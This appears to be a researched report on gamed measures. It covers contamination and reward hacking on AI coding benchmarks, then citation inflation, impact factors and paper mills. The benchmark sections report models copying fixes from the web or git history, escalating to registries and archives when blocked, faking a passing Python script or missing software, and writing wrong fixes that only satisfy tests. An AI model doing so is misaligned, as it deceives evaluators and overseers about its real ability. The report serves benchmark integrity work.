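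A task can also be unfair without being impossible. If the tests require a function name that the instructions don't mention, a model may guess it from similar names elsewhere in the repository.

The remaining possibility is that the model knows the original fix, which passes every test, even the unreasonable ones, because the developer wrote the tests for it. A model that solves the problem by itself may fail because it chose a different function name from the one the tests expect. Tests that are too strict therefore lower scores and favour models that copy the original fix.

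### Cursor's sealed test

Cursor, which makes programming tools, measured how often models looked up the fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an AI auditor that read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, one per task, without being told which had passed. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Usually the model found the corrected code on the public web. Less often, it found the fix in the git history supplied with the task, a record of code changes that included some made after the bug report.

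Jain then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloads from approved software libraries. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The model's score fell by 14 points. It would have fallen by about 55 if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks on which it looked up the fix, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when Scale AI blocked the site.

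Cursor competes with Anthropic's programming tool, so it had a reason to publicise an inflated score for Claude. But the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor also found that models looked for the fix more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping, so these figures depend on the prompt as well as the model.

Older models barely benefited from lookup. In Jain's test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in the sealed environment. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also hid the git history and blocked GitHub. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Claude Opus 4.5 51.4%, compared with 51.6% in Anthropic's own report, and Opus 4.6 56.7%, compared with Anthropic's 53.4%. CAIS and Anthropic ran the models with different software, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but they don't suggest that Anthropic's figures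 depended on lookup.

Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) found in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that cheating then rose sharply and fell again. They compared Anthropic's models on 49 Pro tasks that all of them had passed, and measured the share of tasks on which each model had clearly cheated in at least one passing attempt. This share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. In later comparisons, it was 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model that stops cheating may fail a task, which removes that task from the comparison, but this explains only about 7 points of the fall between the two Fable models. Some models may also have had less access to the web or the git history than others, so the fall doesn't prove that newer models are more honest.

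Training on such tasks can teach a model to look up fixes. At the AI company Poolside, a model's score on Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin found that the model had been reading fixes in the git history. When they removed the later history, it looked on GitHub, and when they blocked GitHub, it tried package registries and web archives. Telling the model not to copy existing solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it.

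### Two attempts to repair Pro

In September 2026, researchers released SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks access to sites that host code, hides files that would reveal the tests, and revises 102 tasks that users or auditors had reported as faulty. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 failures became passes.

Scale AI's own repair, SWE-Bench Pro V2, followed in October. AI agents looked for faults by comparing each task's instructions with its tests and original fix, and by examining failed runs by strong models to see whether the grader had rejected reasonable work. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the problems the agents found. Whenever they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix had to solve the task from the new instructions and pass the hidden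 tests.

In all, Scale AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Dan and colleagues list the faults as follows:

| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader or its environment decides the result | 228 | 19 | Lowers them |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
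| Tests miss part of the required change | 1 | 33 | Raises them |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice the 30% that OpenAI estimated were broken. But for 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the grader from running thousands of unrelated tests. The other 257 tasks are 35% of the benchmark, close to the 34% that OpenAI's engineers had judged broken.

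Scale AI also blocked models' internet access during the test and began grading their code in a fresh copy of the environment. Under the old setup, a program could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". Some models that couldn't download a piece of software had also made a fake version of it, which passed in their own environment but not in the fresh copy.

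On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). The lowest-scoring of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. The repairs explain some of the improvement over scores on the original Pro. In one task, the instructions were to preserve application names exactly, but the test accepted only solutions that shortened "Sample.app" to "Sample". No system had solved this task before engineers corrected the instructions, and afterwards all five systems in that comparison did.

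A score of 99.4% means V2 can no longer separate the best models. Scale AI therefore also reports results on the 51 hardest tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues say that even on these tasks, the differences among the top four systems are too small to rank them.

### Wrong fixes that still pass

Most of the faults that Scale AI found had been lowering scores, partly because people investigate when a good model fails, while a wrong answer that passes looks like any other success. OpenAI's first audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed, and one of Scale AI's two searches examined only failed runs. V2's engineers also didn't write new tests, and they usually discarded a task if they noticed that its tests were too weak.

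In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for errors that raise scores by asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write wrong fixes that would still pass. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. One task was to write a program that rewrites search queries, and the model instead wrote a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, it wrote a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted input but rejected only the two examples in the tests.

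Models rather than people judged whether these fixes were wrong, but each fix also failed an additional test that the original fix passed, which makes the result more convincing. The sample suggests that about 16% to 32% of V2's tasks have this weakness. The true share may be higher, because the model had only two attempts at each task and another 35 tasks had passing answers that Rajan could not classify.

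Opus 5's score is not necessarily 23 points too high, because Rajan deliberately asked for wrong fixes, and in one of the two attempts the model could read the tests. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, he found wrong fixes that could pass 9 of 112 tasks. But when he checked 1,344 passing answers from five leading models, he confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That figure is also a minimum, but it suggests that models rarely exploit weak tests when asked simply to solve the task.

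The percentage of tasks that accept wrong fixes also depends on which model is trying to write them. On a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found passing fixes that behaved differently from the original fix on 22% of the tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Some of those differences were harmless. Sonnet 5.5's fix behaved differently in a case described in the bug report on only 22% of the tasks.

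Weak tests matter more in training, where a model is rewarded for any fix that passes, even a wrong one. Rajan checked a public set of runs that researchers had used to train a programming model. Each run had been kept because its code passed the tests. Of 873 fixes that differed from the original, 169 behaved differently in a case that the bug report described, and a model reviewer judged 60 of those to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. With a second reviewer, the figure was 6.4% if both had to call a fix wrong and 10.5% if only one did. In another training set, the figure was 5.4%. One of the rewarded fixes checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned stored answers. Rajan did not measure whether training on such examples makes a model worse.

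### Did the drop from Verified to Pro measure leakage?

In 2025 the best models scored over 70% on Verified but only about 23% on Pro. Scale Labs attributes the drop to Pro's greater difficulty and realism. The evidence, including some that Scale Labs did not mention, mostly supports that explanation over leaked answers as the cause.

The run limits alone lowered GPT-5's score by about 16 points. Pro's tasks were also much bigger: their original fixes averaged 107 lines, compared with 5 to 14 for most fixes in Verified. The later audits also found that many of Pro's tests rejected correct work.

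Comparing scores on private and public code gives a rough idea of how much exposure to public code might raise scores. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the startups' code, which models are unlikely to have seen, and 22.7% on Pro's public tasks. GPT-5 scored about 8 points lower on the startups' code. Even if exposure caused all of these differences, they are much smaller than the gap of almost 50 points between Verified and Pro. But Pro's public code may have leaked less than Verified's, so this comparison could underestimate how much leakage raised scores on Verified.

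The later scores on V2 also count against the leakage explanation. All 11 systems scored above 87%, even though they couldn't look anything up. We would expect them to struggle if models had done well on Verified mainly because of leaked answers. However, these models are newer than those that scored 23% on Pro, and V2 leaves out 89 of the original tasks. The fixes were also public before these models were trained, so some may have memorised them. Running GPT-5 on V2 with generous limits would be a better test. A high score would suggest that faulty tasks and tight limits had caused much of the original drop.

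*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of 100 tasks that engineers wrote specifically for the test. Most of the original solutions have not been published. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% on these tasks, compared with 99.1% on V2, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, compared with 96.9%. We can't use these drops to measure how much memorised fixes had raised the V2 scores, because Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, and half of the original solutions change more than 471 lines of code.

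To measure that, researchers would need unseen tasks that match the old ones in difficulty, as GSM1k matched GSM8k. Scale AI may already have them, because it designed Pro's 858 held-out tasks to resemble the public ones and kept them to check for overfitting. But it has said it won't publish results for those tasks on its public leaderboards.

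## How are citation counts and journal impact factors inflated?

Scientific publishing's nearest equivalents to benchmark scores are the journal impact factor, which people use to rank journals, and the h-index, which they use to rank researchers. Both are based on citation counts, and authors can add a citation to a paper with almost no effort.

### How the two measures work

The data company Clarivate calculates impact factors from its citation database, Web of Science. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives this formula for the 2025 impact factor, which came out in June 2026:

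impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) / (number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

Suppose a small journal published 40 articles in those two years, and they received 60 citations in 2025. Its impact factor is 1.5, and another 20 citations would raise it to 2.0. A journal with 4,000 articles and 6,000 citations also has an impact factor of 1.5, but 20 more citations would only raise it to 1.505, which Clarivate would round to 1.5.

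Large journals can also inflate their impact factors, because they have more authors to ask for citations. If a journal publishes the same number of articles each year and each new article includes one extra citation to the journal's articles from the previous two years, its impact factor rises by 0.5, whatever the journal's size.

A journal can also raise its impact factor without new citations by having some of its articles reclassified. The formula counts citations to editorials, letters and other short pieces, but divides the total by the number of articles and reviews only. A journal with 100 articles and 250 citations has an impact factor of 2.5. If 20 of those articles were reclassified as "editorial material" and kept their citations, the impact factor would rise to 250/80, or about 3.1. Clarivate classifies each section of a journal by features such as abstracts, length and reference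 lists, and accepts corrections once a year. It also publishes a newer measure, the Journal Citation Indicator, which avoids this problem by counting only citations to articles and reviews.

The h-index is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. One more citation to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth would raise the h-index to 5, but a thousand more to the first paper would leave it at 4. Someone who wants a higher h-index therefore gains most from citations to papers just short of the next threshold.

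Authors can supply these citations themselves. If a researcher writes 20 papers, each citing all the earlier ones, the first paper gets 19 citations, the second 18, and so on. The researcher then has an h-index of 10, even if nobody else has cited the work.

### Where the extra citations come from

Twenty journals lost their impact factors in 2025 because of unusual citation patterns, according to Retraction Watch's *Citation issues cost these 20 journals their impact factors this year* (2025). Sixteen had cited themselves too much. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) shows that *Media Education*, a Russian journal, supplied 92% of the citations in its own impact factor. Without these self-citations, its impact factor would have been less than a tenth as high. The lowest share among the sixteen was 49%, which roughly doubles an impact factor.

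These figures don't show why the journals cited themselves so often. A journal in a small specialism may have few other journals that could cite it. Clarivate told Retraction Watch (2024) that it does not presume a motive or accuse the journals of wrongdoing.

Some editors do demand citations, however. *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012) surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. It counted a request as coercive only if the editor asked for more citations to the journal without naming relevant work or suggesting that the manuscript had overlooked something. A substantial minority of respondents had experienced this. Most respondents disapproved of the practice, but many said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal known for it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the survey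 is better evidence that coercion exists than of exactly how common it is.

Reviewers can demand citations to particular researchers in the same way. According to Retraction Watch, a 2024 paper on hydrogen stated that reviewers had "strongly requested" 13 references that were "completely irrelevant to the present work". One researcher was an author of all 13. The journal later retracted the paper. In another case, 53 of a paper's 64 references were to one researcher's work.

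Self-citation is harder to judge, because scientists often build on their own earlier results. It becomes a problem when the references are irrelevant to the paper. The IEEE, an engineering publisher, attached warnings to 93 conference papers by one professor, saying that such self-citations had inflated the citation count.

Groups can cite each other to avoid citing themselves. When journals do this, Clarivate calls it citation stacking, and The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) uses the informal name "citation cartel". In the 2024 citation data behind Clarivate's 2025 decisions, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*. Of its citations to that journal, 83% were to work from the two years that count towards the impact factor. Clarivate withheld both journals' impact factors.

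Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, looked for similar patterns among individual researchers. They matched 9,431 authors who published mainly in low-impact journals with authors in the same subject who had a similar recent h-index but published mainly in high-impact ones. The first group cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, and their rate of mutual citation was 4.7 times as high. But the rates were low in both groups, with citations to co-authors averaging 0.4% in the first and 0.06% in the second.

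The matching may account for part of the difference. Someone who publishes in little-read journals and still has the same h-index as a colleague in well-known ones probably gets more citations from people they know. That could be because they trade citations, or because only a few people work on their subject.

Researchers can also buy citations. For *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) posed as an invented scientist and bought citations from a citation-boosting service. The citations counted on Google Scholar, a search engine that also displays researchers' citation totals and h-indexes. It collects papers from across the web, including sites that do not review uploads.

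Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, studied what such a service may look like from the outside. One of the researchers had found a nonsensical paper online that falsely listed them as an author. This led the researchers to five accounts on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. The accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers, roughly 1,000 of which seemed to exist to boost citation counts. The researchers found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, which often favoured the same few authors. One author had 436 citations on the site, 224 of them from these groups.

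An author who appears in the lists may not have paid, because the service may cite other people to make the pattern less obvious. The researchers also captured only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that looked identical may have differed in the references they missed. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many supposedly independent papers to supply half of one author's citations.

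Nobody knows how common this is. Erdoğan and colleagues cite a 2022 study of more than 20,000 biomedical authors, in which Wren and Georgescu looked for papers that cited one other author unusually often. They estimated that up to about 16% of the authors may have been involved in manipulating reference lists to some degree.

### Did Italy's promotion rules increase self-citation?

Italy is the best-known case of a country tying promotion to citation counts. Under a 2010 law, researchers had to obtain a national qualification before they could become associate or full professors. In the sciences, they had to meet thresholds for publications, citations and a version of the h-index, and self-citations counted.

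Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich examined the effects in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019). For each of a group of large, rich countries, they calculated "inwardness", the share of citations to that country's papers that came from papers with at least one author in the same country. This includes both self-citations and citations between compatriots. Italy's inwardness rose sharply after the reform, and no other country in the group showed a similar change. They concluded that Italian researchers had begun citing themselves and each other more to meet the thresholds.

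National data can't show who changed their behaviour. International collaboration can also raise inwardness, because a German paper with an Italian co-author also counts as Italian, and its references to Italian work count as inward. But collaboration was growing in the other countries too, so it doesn't easily explain why Italy stood out.

Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues followed individual scientists instead. *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, also from 2019, reports that self-citations rose most among assistant professors, associate professors and scientists with relatively few citations. These groups had the most to gain, and full professors had no further promotion to qualify for. This is stronger evidence of a response to the rules than the national trend is, because a general change in how Italians write papers should have affected full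 professors too.

The dispute is mainly about how much of the increase the rules caused. The thresholds also rewarded publishing more, and people who write more papers make more self-citations even if they cite themselves at the same rate in each paper. For example, a researcher who cites five of their own earlier papers in each new one would go from 20 self-citations a year to 30 by writing six papers instead of four. Italy also introduced a new national assessment of universities at about the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the promotion rules.

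Later studies used more data and reached more moderate conclusions. *The practice of self-citations* (2020), by Peroni and colleagues, found that self-citation increased in several disciplines but was strongly linked to the new rules in fewer than half of the disciplines examined. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021), by Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, adjusted for factors such as the number of papers and co-authors. It still found an increase in every discipline, but the increase was modest on average, and very few people had extreme self-citation rates. The rules probably encouraged self-citation, mostly by leading many people to cite themselves slightly more.

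### Have the measures become less informative?

Inflated numbers can still rank people correctly, as in the earlier example where leaked answers raised every test score equally. To find out whether citation measures have become less informative, researchers need to compare them with other evidence of scientific merit repeatedly over time.

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Koltun and Hafner compared researchers' h-indexes with their scientific awards, which they used as evidence of merit, in biology, computer science, economics and physics. They found that the correlation between the two had fallen substantially.

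They linked the decline mainly to changes in authorship. A paper with 1,000 authors counts in full towards each author's h-index. Suppose one physicist has 50 papers, each with 1,000 authors and 1,000 citations, and another has 20 papers, each with two authors and 40 citations. Their h-indexes are 50 and 20. Koltun and Hafner also calculated a fractional version, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before working out *h*. The first physicist's fractional index is 1, and the second's is still 20.

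The fractional index matched awards better and held up better over time. This suggests that larger teams caused much of the decline, since dividing credit among co-authors would not remove most bought or coerced citations. But team size can also be gamed. Five researchers who would each have written two papers a year can put all five names on all ten, and each then appears five times as productive. A long author list may reflect an experiment that needed a thousand people or an agreement to share credit, and the fractional index divides the credit the same way in both cases.

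Awards are also an imperfect standard, because committees may look at citations when choosing winners and they overlook plenty of good scientists. Awards and citations can still diverge widely. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), a report for two international mathematical organisations, describes Edward Dunne's analysis of the 89 mathematicians on Clarivate's 2019 list of Highly Cited Researchers. Only five of them had won any of 29 major prizes, which had gone to 636 people in all. Eleven of the 89 gave their main affiliation as a medical university in Taiwan that has no mathematics programme.

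Some of this gap has causes other than manipulation. The prizes go back much further than the citation data, and their winners most often work in algebraic geometry and number theory, subjects not represented in the highly cited group. More than a third of that group worked on differential equations, where papers may attract more citations. The comparison also covers only one year, so it can't show whether the list had become less informative.

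In *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (2019), Fire and Guestrin used data on many millions of papers to study changes over a much longer period. They found that papers had become shorter, author lists and reference lists had grown longer, and self-citations had increased. They concluded that paper counts, citation counts and impact factors had all become less useful.

Fire and Guestrin's data clearly show inflation. If the average reference list grows from 20 to 40 items, the average paper receives twice as many citations from the same number of new papers, so a count of 50 means less than it used to. But that alone doesn't affect comparisons between papers of the same age and field. Fire and Guestrin did not compare the measures with independent judgements of quality, so their study provides less evidence than Koltun and Hafner's about whether the rankings had become worse.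 Reference lists may also have grown because authors give credit more thoroughly or because search engines make related work easier to find.

Lozano, Larivière and Gingras reported in *The weakening relationship between the impact factor and papers' citations in the digital age* (2012) that the link between a journal's impact factor and the number of citations its papers receive had strengthened for most of the twentieth century but weakened since about 1990. They also found that a growing share of the most cited papers appeared outside the journals with the highest impact factors. The link probably weakened because readers began finding papers individually online instead of reading particular journals, a change unrelated to gaming.

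The impact factor is an average, so it was never a precise guide to single papers. If one article in a journal has 91 citations and nine others have 1 each, the average is 10, which describes none of them. Clarivate says in its guide that the factor does not reflect the performance of an article.

Waltman and Traag argue in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2020) that the impact factor can still be useful for this purpose, because a paper's citation count is also a noisy measure of its value. If a journal's reviewers select papers of similar value, and citations depend heavily on luck, the journal's average may be a better estimate of a paper's value than the paper's own count. This is the same reasoning as halving the exam marks in the earlier example to allow for luck. But the argument doesn't work if the reviewers select poorly or the journal has inflated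 its average.

### What Clarivate removes

Clarivate's main sanction is to withhold, or "suppress", a journal's impact factor for a year. It compares each journal's self-citations with the norm for its subject and calculates how far the journal's rank would change without them. For citation stacking, it checks how much one journal contributes to another's impact factor and how many of those citations fall within the two years used to calculate it. Publishers can appeal, and suppressed journals stay in Web of Science unless a separate review removes them.

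Clarivate suppressed 33 journals in 2020, 3 in 2022, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. *Sesión D5* (Delgado, 2026) reports 8 suppressions in 2026, out of 22,643 journals listed. The number rose in 2024 partly because Clarivate added about 7,200 journals to the rankings. The fall in 2026 could mean that fewer journals manipulate their citations, or that more of them have learned to stay within the limits.

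The system catches only extreme cases. Every journal on the 2025 self-citation list had a self-citation share of at least 49%, but if even a third of the citations in a journal's impact factor are its own, the factor is 50% higher than it would be without them. The system also compares journals with others in their subject, so if journals across a field start citing themselves more, the norm rises too. Clarivate tightened its method in 2020 because new kinds of problematic citation networks had appeared.

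Since 2025, Clarivate has also excluded citations to and from retracted papers when calculating impact factors. This changed the impact factors of only 1% of journals in the first year. Web of Science's editor-in-chief, Nandita Quaderi, told 张 (2026), in *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励*, that retracted items make up just 0.04% of the database. The change can still matter to a small journal. In Clarivate's example, a journal with 10 articles loses two such citations and its impact factor falls from 1.0 to 0.8, while a journal with 1,015 articles loses four and stays at 4.7.

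The new rule has two weaknesses. It covers only retractions made by the end of the year in which the citations appeared, so a fraudulent paper that goes undetected for three years will already have contributed to its journal's impact factor. Retracted papers also still count in the denominator, so a journal that retracts a well-cited paper lowers its own impact factor, even when the retraction is justified.

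Clarivate has intervened much more often in its list of Highly Cited Researchers, which starts from the 1% of papers with the most citations in each field and year. It excluded about 500 people over integrity concerns in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). The 2025 list contained 6,868 people, so Clarivate excluded roughly one person for every three it listed. It excluded 432 of the 2,400 for publishing implausibly many papers. Other grounds include excessive self-citation, unusual citation within a group, and retractions for misconduct.

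Clarivate also began checking more thoroughly, so the rising number of exclusions does not prove that manipulation is increasing. Before 2025 it applied some of its checks by hand, and only to particular regions or disciplines. In 2025 it applied them to everyone, and also discarded highly cited papers by people it had excluded the year before. As a result, only 60% of the researchers on the 2024 list kept their place, compared with about 70% the year before, according to Clarivate's *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards*. Clarivate stresses that someone can also miss the list for harmless reasons, such as having citations from too narrow a group. The checks continued for the 2026 list, which names 6,802 people, according to *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单* (王 and 宛, 2026).

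Clarivate dropped mathematics from its list of highly cited researchers in 2023, explaining that mathematicians publish and cite so little that small increases can distort the results. When it restored the subject in 2025, with 65 researchers, it asked the mathematician Domingo Docampo to check the names with his own algorithm, which takes the quality of the citing papers into account. The two methods agreed. This is reassuring about simple forms of manipulation, but both methods rely on citations, so their agreement doesn't show that the 65 are the most influential mathematicians.

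### Can software detect the manipulation?

Software can find citation patterns that no editor would notice in a single paper. Spanakis and colleagues trained a program to flag authors whose citations were unusual overall and far more inward-looking than those of authors in high-impact journals. It flagged 277 people, 93.5% of whom published mainly in low-impact journals. The largest connected group had 23 members, and those at its edges mostly cited a few at its centre.

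The 93.5% figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers gave extra weight to the features that best separated the two sets of authors, which made the program likely to flag mostly people from low-impact journals. They also had no list of known offenders to check the results against, and they say their labels do not imply misconduct. A flag is a reason to read the papers and see whether the references make sense.

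Identical reference lists are a more specific warning sign, because honest authors rarely produce them. When Erdoğan and colleagues ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers, they found 309 groups, but most were small and probably arose because the data left out many references. A seller could easily avoid this test by shuffling the references or adding a few random ones.

Another approach is to publish the figures with and without the suspicious citations so that readers can compare them. *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (Ioannidis, 2026) does this for self-citations in a public database of top-cited scientists. The database also gives citations to and from retracted papers, an h-index adjusted for co-authorship, and the ratio of a researcher's citations to the number of papers that cite the researcher. A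 ratio of 5 means that the average citing paper refers to five of the researcher's works, which might lead a hiring committee to look more closely. Citations bought one at a time from many different papers would not raise this ratio, and excluding self-citations would not remove them.

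## What happens when jobs and pay depend on the number of papers?

Researchers can publish more by working longer hours, but they can also split one study into several papers, choose easier questions, check their results less carefully or pay someone else to write their papers. Some governments and universities have openly rewarded researchers for publishing more papers, and their experience is the most direct evidence of how researchers respond.

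### Australia's funding formula

In the mid-1990s the Australian government began to distribute some of its university research money by a formula that counted publications, research income and graduate students. A paper in an obscure journal earned as much as one in a famous journal. Between 1995 and 2000 each new paper was worth $761 to $1,061, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it.

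*Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade, with much of the growth in less cited journals. In a ranking of 11 countries by citation impact, Australia had fallen from sixth place in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler concluded that a funding formula based on publication counts had encouraged researchers to publish more without regard to quality.

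The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Australia fell to tenth place before the formula had paid out, although Butler adds that the gap to ninth place kept widening afterwards. An average citation count can also fall without any harm to good research. If a department publishes 100 papers with 10 citations each, then adds 25 papers with 5 each, its average falls from 10 to 9, but its total rises from 1,000 citations to 1,125.

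*Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom, 2017) repeated the analysis with more years of data and rejected Butler's main conclusions, including the claim that impact had declined as output rose. Australia did publish more, but researchers still dispute whether the formula made its research worse.

Norway tried to avoid the problem by giving more weight to papers in better journals. One comparison concluded that this had worked better than Australia's simple count of papers, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the comparison's own evidence contradicts that conclusion.

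### Cash bonuses in China

Chinese universities paid researchers directly for publishing papers. Around 1990 the physics department at Nanjing University began paying $25 for each paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, and other universities copied the idea. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 bonus policies from 100 universities. The policies offered between $30 and $165,000 for a single paper. In 2016 the average bonus was $43,783 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* and $984 for one in *PLOS ONE*, a large and less selective journal. For comparison, the average professor earned about $8,600 a year.

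One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and received more than half of the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. He kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them in the same way. This may have been honest work, but it left little time for a slower project that might have failed.

Less prestigious universities paid more for papers, offering an average of $1,661 for one in *PLOS ONE* in 2016, compared with $401 at elite universities. The elite universities already had plenty of papers and had begun to pay for publication in prestigious journals instead. Zhejiang University, for example, raised its bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015, and cut its bonus for *PLOS ONE* from $900 to nothing.

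It is unclear how much the bonuses increased output. China's international papers rose about 18-fold between 1995 and 2013, but its research spending rose 34-fold, and researchers also needed papers for promotion. Quan and colleagues did not test whether universities that paid more also published more.

### How poor methods can spread without cheating

Rewards for volume could make research less reliable even if no researcher responds to them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show this with a computer model of 100 laboratories. All of them are honest, but some are more careful than others. Each lab has a power *W*, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an effort *e* between 1 and 100, which is how much care it takes. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

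false positive rate = *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

chance of starting a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

One hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These are the results for a careful lab and a hasty one, both with a power of 0.8, if they test only new hypotheses:

| | Careful lab (*e* = 75) | Hasty lab (*e* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
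| Studies per 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Papers per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

The hasty lab publishes 2.5 times as many papers. It even makes slightly more true discoveries (6.1 per 100 rounds, compared with 5.0), but it publishes them alongside nearly 14 false ones, and readers can't tell which are which.

At the end of each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most credit from publishing, much as a successful professor's students go on to run their own labs. The new lab inherits its parent's habits, with occasional small random changes. Hasty labs publish more, so the program copies them more often, and average effort falls over many generations. If it fell all the way to 1, 88% of published findings would be false.

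Replication, or repeating published studies to check them, did not prevent this. Smaldino and McElreath made every replication publishable and took 100 papers' worth of credit from a lab whenever one of its findings failed to replicate. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful labs could score higher on average, but a few hasty labs escaped detection by luck. Those labs had the highest scores, and the program copies the highest scorers.

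The evidence that this has happened in real science is less conclusive. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated calls for larger samples. The lack of improvement fits the idea that careful methods aren't rewarded, but the model predicts a decline. Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that publication volume is rarely the only thing that decides a scientist's career.

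The outcome also depends on how often hypotheses are true. If half of them were true instead of a tenth, the hasty lab would publish only 1.4 times as many papers as the careful one. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) models labs that can put effort into theory to pick more promising hypotheses, and finds that careful methods can then survive.

### How paper mills work

Some researchers buy their papers. A paper mill is a business that sells manuscripts, places on a paper's list of authors, or citations. A Russian company called International Publisher began posting offers on a public website in December 2018. Nearly every offer gave the paper's topic, the number of author places for sale and their price, the journal's ranking and an approximate publication date. Buyers learned the journal's name only after paying. By March 2022 the company claimed on the site to have sold 5,961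 places, according to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021).

*BuyTheBy* (2026) collects 18,710 paper mill advertisements with 51,812 dated prices. The blog Journal Metrics (2026) puts the median price of first place on the author list at about $800. That is less than the average bonus Chinese universities paid for a *PLOS ONE* paper in 2016, so a buyer at such a university could have made a profit. Journalists from *Nature* found 53 published papers whose titles matched advertisements in the collection, and journals had retracted only five of them.

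To get their papers past peer review, some paper mills invent reviewers, bribe editors or place their own people on editorial boards, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Publishers that charge authors a fee lose money when they reject a paper, which gives them a reason to check papers less carefully.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for such arrangements at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper (*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, 2025). They flagged 45 editors, mostly because unusually many of the papers they accepted were later retracted or publicly criticised. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. That is a strong sign that something went wrong, though it doesn't prove that any particular editor was corrupt.

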